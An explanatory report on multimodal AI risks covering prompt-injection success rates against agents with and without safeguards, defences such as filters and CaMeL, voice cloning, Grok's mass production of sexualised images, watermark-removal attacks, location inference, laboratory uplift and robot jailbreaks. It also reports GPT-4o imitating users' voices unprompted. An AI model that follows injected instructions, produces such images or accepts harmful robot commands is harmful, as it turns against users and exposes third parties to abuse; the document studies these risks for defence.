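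| Fable 5.1 at work on | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without / with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% / 2.05% | 31 / 18 of 40 |
| Code, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% / 12.80% | 38 / 36 of 40 |
| A computer screen | 200 | 0.07% / 0.07% | 2 / 2 of 14 |
| A web browser | 10 | 2.64% / 0% | 10 / 0 of 110 |

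The safeguards are probes that inspect incoming content for injected instructions. In the browser test, a second filter also checked the agent's actions.

The high coding figures come from a separate filter in Fable 5.1, which detects dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter passed on about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack; all the successful attacks came through the older model. The filter made these attacks more likely to succeed, but the comparison may overstate how much safer the newer model is, because the attacks that triggered the filter may also have been the most effective ones.

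Repeated attempts help attackers, but less than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. At 2.64% per attempt, ten browser attempts on each of the 110 scenarios would break about 26 of them. The actual number was 10, so a few scenarios were much more vulnerable than the rest. With safeguards, no scenarios were broken, but this doesn't rule out a low success rate. If attackers could break 2.7% of such scenarios, a test of 110 would still find none about one time in twenty.

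Models' resistance to attacks on screens has improved quickly. In February, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test was probably the same size as the one in which Fable 5.1 failed twice, though the attacker may have changed between the two tests. Reasoning before acting also seems to help, as Opus 5 failed in 0.18% of screen attempts with extended reasoning and 3.57% without it.

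The card also compares developers, using 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public contests. These attacks are fixed, so they do not adapt to the model. The figures show the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
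| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. The comparison predates Gemini 4. Such scores also depend heavily on which attacks the test includes. The Decoder reported 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier version of the test, compared with 4.8% on the later one. Between the two versions, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed which filters were running.

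TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's results. GPT-5.6 had few failures when the attack arrived directly in the chat, but more when it came through tools and outside content, which agents need to be useful.

### What is specific to pictures

Text-only agents share most of the prompt injection risk that multimodal agents face. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that any AI that may encounter untrusted input is vulnerable (quoted in Willison, 2025).

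The measurements do not consistently show that models are more vulnerable on screens. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, Fable 5.1 was weakest on screens, failing 4.1% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. With adaptive attackers, results were far worse in coding than on screens. But the two adaptive tests do not show that screens are safer, because they used different attackers and scenarios, and the older model distorted the coding result.

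Injected sentences also transfer between models much more easily than Schaeffer and colleagues' altered images did. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of the attacks on one agent in Gray Swan's public contests also worked on others. This is probably because all models interpret a sentence in much the same way, whereas an altered image exploits the details of one network.

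An attacker can also change a picture invisibly, and a program that searches text for suspicious phrases will miss words that exist only as pixels. The evidence is again mixed on whether these problems make Anthropic's probes less effective on screens. With Fable 5, the probes cut successful attempts by 23% on screens and 61% in coding. With Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, the reductions were 79% on screens and only 7% in coding.

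### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data and teaches the model to respond properly anyway. For small changes to an image, the aim is to find parameters $\theta$ that minimise the error under the worst allowed change:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $y$ is the correct output and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. Searching for the worst change is expensive. If the search takes ten steps, each training example needs roughly eleven times the usual computation. Image classifiers trained this way have usually lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Training against injected instructions seems cheaper in that respect. Google DeepMind (2025) found that it lowered attack success against Gemini without significantly hurting normal tasks, but warned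 that no model becomes completely immune.

Input randomisation adds noise to an image, or crops or compresses it, before the model processes it. This is cheap and can disrupt a carefully tuned pattern, but an attacker who expects it can often find a pattern that survives. A more rigorous version runs a classifier on many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has probability $p$, above one half, no change smaller than

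$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $R$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the guarantee covers changes up to $R=0.32$. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that is about a fifth of one brightness step each. The guarantee is real but tiny for an image of this size, and it requires running the model many times. It also applies to a choice between fixed answers, whereas a chat model writes open-ended text.

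Robust encoders are a more practical option for existing multimodal models. Developers retrain only the image encoder, so that slightly altered images produce nearly the same vectors as the originals. Christian Schlarmann and colleagues did this with CLIP in 2024 and could put the new encoder into a finished model without retraining the language model. The new encoder resisted altered images much better but did somewhat worse on clean ones. Robust encoders don't stop instructions written in plain letters, because a useful encoder has to preserve readable text.

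Separating instructions from data would address injection more directly. Databases had a similar weakness, and engineers largely fixed it by sending commands and user data through separate channels. A language model has no such separation, but developers can build one around it. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, one model plans the actions from the user's request alone, and another reads untrusted content but cannot change the plan. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a test of office-style agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This design suits a screen-operating agent poorly, because the agent often cannot choose its next click until it has processed the untrusted content on the screen.

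Filters can check what enters the model, as Anthropic's probes do, but their quality matters a great deal. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its old safeguards lowered successful attacks only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered them to 1.4%. Filters also cause delays and false alarms.

Asking the user to confirm an action works the same way whether the attack came through text, images or sound, because the user checks what the agent is about to do. Confirmation is most useful before payments, deletions and messages to other people, which are hard to undo. But someone who has to approve every click will soon approve without looking, and few people can check a log of hundreds of steps. The request must also show the action itself, such as the real recipient and amount. If it shows only the agent's summary, an agent that has misread a picture may ask the user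 to approve something other than what it is about to do.

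## What new abilities make possible for those who misuse them

In a prompt injection, an outsider turns a model against the person using it. More often, the user intends harm. A text-only model can already write a scam email or answer questions about dangerous subjects, so the added risk from images, sound and movement depends on what they provide that text cannot.

### Imitating a voice

By March 2024, OpenAI's Voice Engine could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, people judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised clones as artificial only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Criminals already use such fakes. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

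Specialised programs can clone a voice well without a multimodal foundation model. A model that processes speech directly can also hold a conversation in that voice, with no human operator and almost no delay.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes rare cases during testing in which the model, without being asked, began to speak in a voice like the user's. This probably happened because the model had learned to continue audio, and the user's voice was part of that audio. OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices recorded with actors, and added a classifier that compares the output with the chosen voice as the model speaks and stops the output if they differ.

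In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. That share is probably lower in real use, because wrong voices are much rarer in ordinary conversations than in a test set. The classifier also protects only OpenAI's own service, and someone who runs an openly available cloning program can leave such a check out.

### Sexual images of real people

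On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made by xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok has a public account on the social network X, where users could reply to someone's photograph with a request to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress women and children. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

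Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The New York Times used two AI models to sort the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a random sample. The research organisation AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), counted people in minimal attire.

| Estimate by | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
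|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| AI Forensics | more than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The differences come at least partly from the definitions. The figure for children is less certain than the others. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging someone's age from a picture adds more error.

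Tools for making sexual deepfakes of real people existed before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for them, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok let users make such images by typing a sentence, and it published the results where the victims and people they knew would find them. This required a model that could both accept photographs and generate pictures.

Better safeguards than Grok's were available. The filters on ChatGPT's image generator, for example, caught nearly all forbidden sexual images in OpenAI's tests. According to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

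X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and about a week later stopped Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that its separate app and website still made sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January and in October began deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

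### What the law now forbids

The EU's ban on "nudification" began to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act. The ban covers realistic images, video and sound that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

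A company may not put a system on the market if the system's purpose is to produce such material. A general-purpose system is also forbidden if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The regulation's examples of these measures include refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

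Much of what Grok produced would probably fall outside the rule on adults, because the regulation excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and many of the images showed women in bikinis. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system privately and not for work, so national criminal law covers the man who makes such a picture of a colleague at home. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing such fakes. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing them a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

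Vergnolle questions whether new rules were the best response when Europe had not enforced the existing ones. The Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. The criticism is fair in X's case, but the Act applies only to online platforms and search engines, as Tech Policy Press points out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*. It may not cover an app whose only function is to undress people in photographs.

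### Watermarks and signed records

The AI Act also requires companies to mark generated content so that software can detect it, as far as is technically feasible. For systems on the market before August 2026, this duty also began on 2 December.

A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in the image or sound itself. In Stable Signature, a method that Pierre Fernandez and colleagues published in 2023, the generator hides a fixed message of 48 bits in every picture. A detector reads 48 bits from any picture and counts how many match the message. An unmarked picture matches each bit by chance half the time, so the probability that it matches at least $\tau$ of them is

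$$P(M\ge\tau)=\sum_{i=\tau}^{48}\binom{48}{i}\,2^{-48}.$$

Requiring 41 of the 48 bits to match gives about one false alarm in three million pictures, and allows for damage that changes up to seven bits. At a false-alarm rate below one in a million, the detector recognised more than 90% of pictures even after the researchers cropped away nine-tenths of each.

Watermarks survive deliberate attacks much less well. An attacker can add noise to a picture and use another image generator to remove the noise, which rebuilds the picture without the watermark. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo developed a different attack, UnMarker, which alters the frequencies that carry the watermark. They reported in 2025 that it removed Google's SynthID watermark from 79% of test images, a figure Google disputed.

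A signed provenance record travels with the file. The camera or image generator computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has been altered since. The main standard is C2PA, also known as Content Credentials. A valid signature is very hard to forge, but anyone can easily remove the record by taking a screenshot, which does not copy it. A device can also sign a file it should not. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that it had not taken.

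Provenance records also help only if platforms display them. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description.

An intact watermark or record of origin is good evidence of where a picture came from, but a missing one is little help in judging whether the picture is real. Such evidence could help a newspaper check a war photograph. It does little for the victim of a sexual fake, who is harmed even if every viewer knows the picture is artificial.

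### Recognising people and places

Specialised programs identify faces very accurately. In a 2018 test by the US standards institute NIST, the best program searched mugshots of about 12 million people and failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches. A multimodal assistant is more convenient and can combine clues. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's camera glasses to a face search engine and a language model, and could learn strangers' names and home addresses within about a minute of meeting them.

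AI labs have mostly tried to prevent people from using models to identify strangers in photographs by training the models to refuse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 with vision declined more than 98% of requests to identify people from photographs. Anthropic stated in its 2025 developer documentation that Claude would not name people in images. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies also forbid building facial recognition databases without consent. But a model that refuses to recognise a face may still read a name badge or a caption, so the 98% refusal rate overstates how well refusals protect strangers.

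For voices, the GPT-4o card gives the share of requests that the model handled as OpenAI intended:

| Type of request | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a speaker by voice (should refuse) | 83% | 98% |
| Identify the speaker of a famous quotation (should answer) | 70% | 83% |
| Infer a speaker's traits (refuse or answer cautiously) | 60% | 84% |

The last row combines two rules. GPT-4o was supposed to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence or religion, which a recording cannot establish, but it could cautiously name an accent. These scores measure behaviour, so they do not show how accurately the model could identify people if someone removed its refusal training.

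Labs have done less to restrict working out where a photograph was taken, which has many harmless uses. PIGEON, a system that Stanford researchers built in 2023, placed more than 40% of street-level pictures within 25 kilometres of the right spot. Weidi Luo and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on 50 photographs of the kind people post online, and it came within a mile of the right place for 60% of them. The test was small, but the results support the worry that a stalker no longer needs an expert to find out where someone took a picture. It is also hard to write a rule for when a model should refuse, because a tourist and a stalker can both ask "Where is this?"

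### Help in the laboratory

A beginner whose experiment has failed often does not know which details matter, and so cannot describe the problem well enough for a text-only model to help. A photograph removes that difficulty because it can show the details an expert would notice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge for an untrained person, so this kind of help matters for biological weapons.

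The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), developed by SecureBio, measures this kind of help with 322 questions on practical laboratory work, including visual knowledge. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct one, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The leading model did better than 94% of the experts, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

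The overall score does not show how much the images contributed. Asking the same questions without the images, as Asadi and colleagues did with medical tests, would give a rough estimate.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether such models help beginners. On computer-based biology tasks, those with access to several models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, with ten people answering the written questions and 47 doing the programming tasks. The models alone often did better than the people using them.

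The advantage nearly disappeared in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks without human guidance. Of those with access to leading models, 5.2% finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

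The trial does not rule out a real benefit, because so few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also got further through most of the steps. The researchers' best estimate is a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

About 60% of the AI group uploaded pictures for analysis, but on the one task with enough successes to study, those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed. People who were struggling may have uploaded more, which would hide a benefit. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model. If beginners learn best by watching someone do the work, models that make instructional video or follow a user's hands through a camera could help them more than the chatbots of 2025 did.

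The UK AI Security Institute is more worried. Its internal studies found that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. techUK's summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, adds that models can combine vision with expert knowledge when giving troubleshooting advice. The institute's finding is compatible with Hong and colleagues' trial, since some people can succeed with AI even if AI does not make success much more common. The models in that trial are also more than a year old.

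### Voice and emotional attachment

A voice can also affect users who intend no harm. In four experiments published in 2016, Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley had people either read a text or hear someone speak it, then guess whether a person or a computer had written it. Hearing the words made people more likely to guess a person, even when a computer had written them. The effect disappeared when the speaker removed the natural variation in pace and intonation, which newer voice models have learned to reproduce.

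Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues tested the longer-term effects in a 2025 study by MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with an expressive voice for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. At moderate use, people in the voice groups were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. This advantage shrank with heavier use, especially for the neutral voice.

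Heavy users in every group tended to be lonelier and more dependent. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Every group used a chatbot, so the study compares voice with text and cannot show whether either is better than no chatbot. Four weeks is also a short time to form an attachment.

### Robots that should refuse

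Vision-language-action models turn instructions into robot movements, so a mistake or a malicious request can injure someone directly. Verbal refusals offer limited protection because some of these models output only movements. An ordinary instruction, such as to put down a hot pan, can also be dangerous if a child's hand is in the way.

Developers test for this mostly by asking models questions. In Google DeepMind's 2025 ASIMOV benchmark, models judge whether an action would be acceptable in scenes from real pictures and in situations based on hospital injury reports. The best model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time when given a set of rules that the researchers had generated automatically. A later version added video. These tests are cheap and safe, but a model that recognises a danger when asked may still carry out the dangerous action, much as models that could identify a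 red light still judged the crossing safe.

SafeAgentBench gave simulated household robots hazardous tasks, and in its 2024 results even the most cautious system refused only about one in ten. In the same year, Alexander Robey and colleagues wrote prompts that got three robots or driving systems controlled by language models, including a commercial robot dog, to accept harmful instructions in every case they tried.

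Robots also need safeguards outside the model. A separate controller can limit speed and force and stop the machine when someone comes too close, whatever the model outputs. These limits prevent many collisions, but a robot that stays within them could still mix cleaning products that are dangerous together.

### What the safety reports of 2026 cover

OpenAI tests the laboratory risk directly. The contents of its *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card list a section on vision and a test called "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which requires stronger safeguards. SecureBio, an outside tester, found those safeguards uneven. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the largest model answered 99% of harmless biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk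 ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

Other developers leave out the image questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives results for only the text questions. It counts 279 questions in the full test, fewer than SecureBio does, and excludes the 172 that need images. The report warns against treating the result as a score on the full test. The omission makes sense for a text-only model, but a developer that later adds vision would have to run the image questions before relying on the old result.

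OpenAI assesses its models against a "High" capability threshold in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It handles voice cloning, sexual images, face recognition and emotional dependence through product rules and filters. This is reasonable if the threshold is meant for catastrophic risks, but no comparable threshold triggers extra safeguards when a model becomes much better at imitating voices or working out where a photograph was taken.
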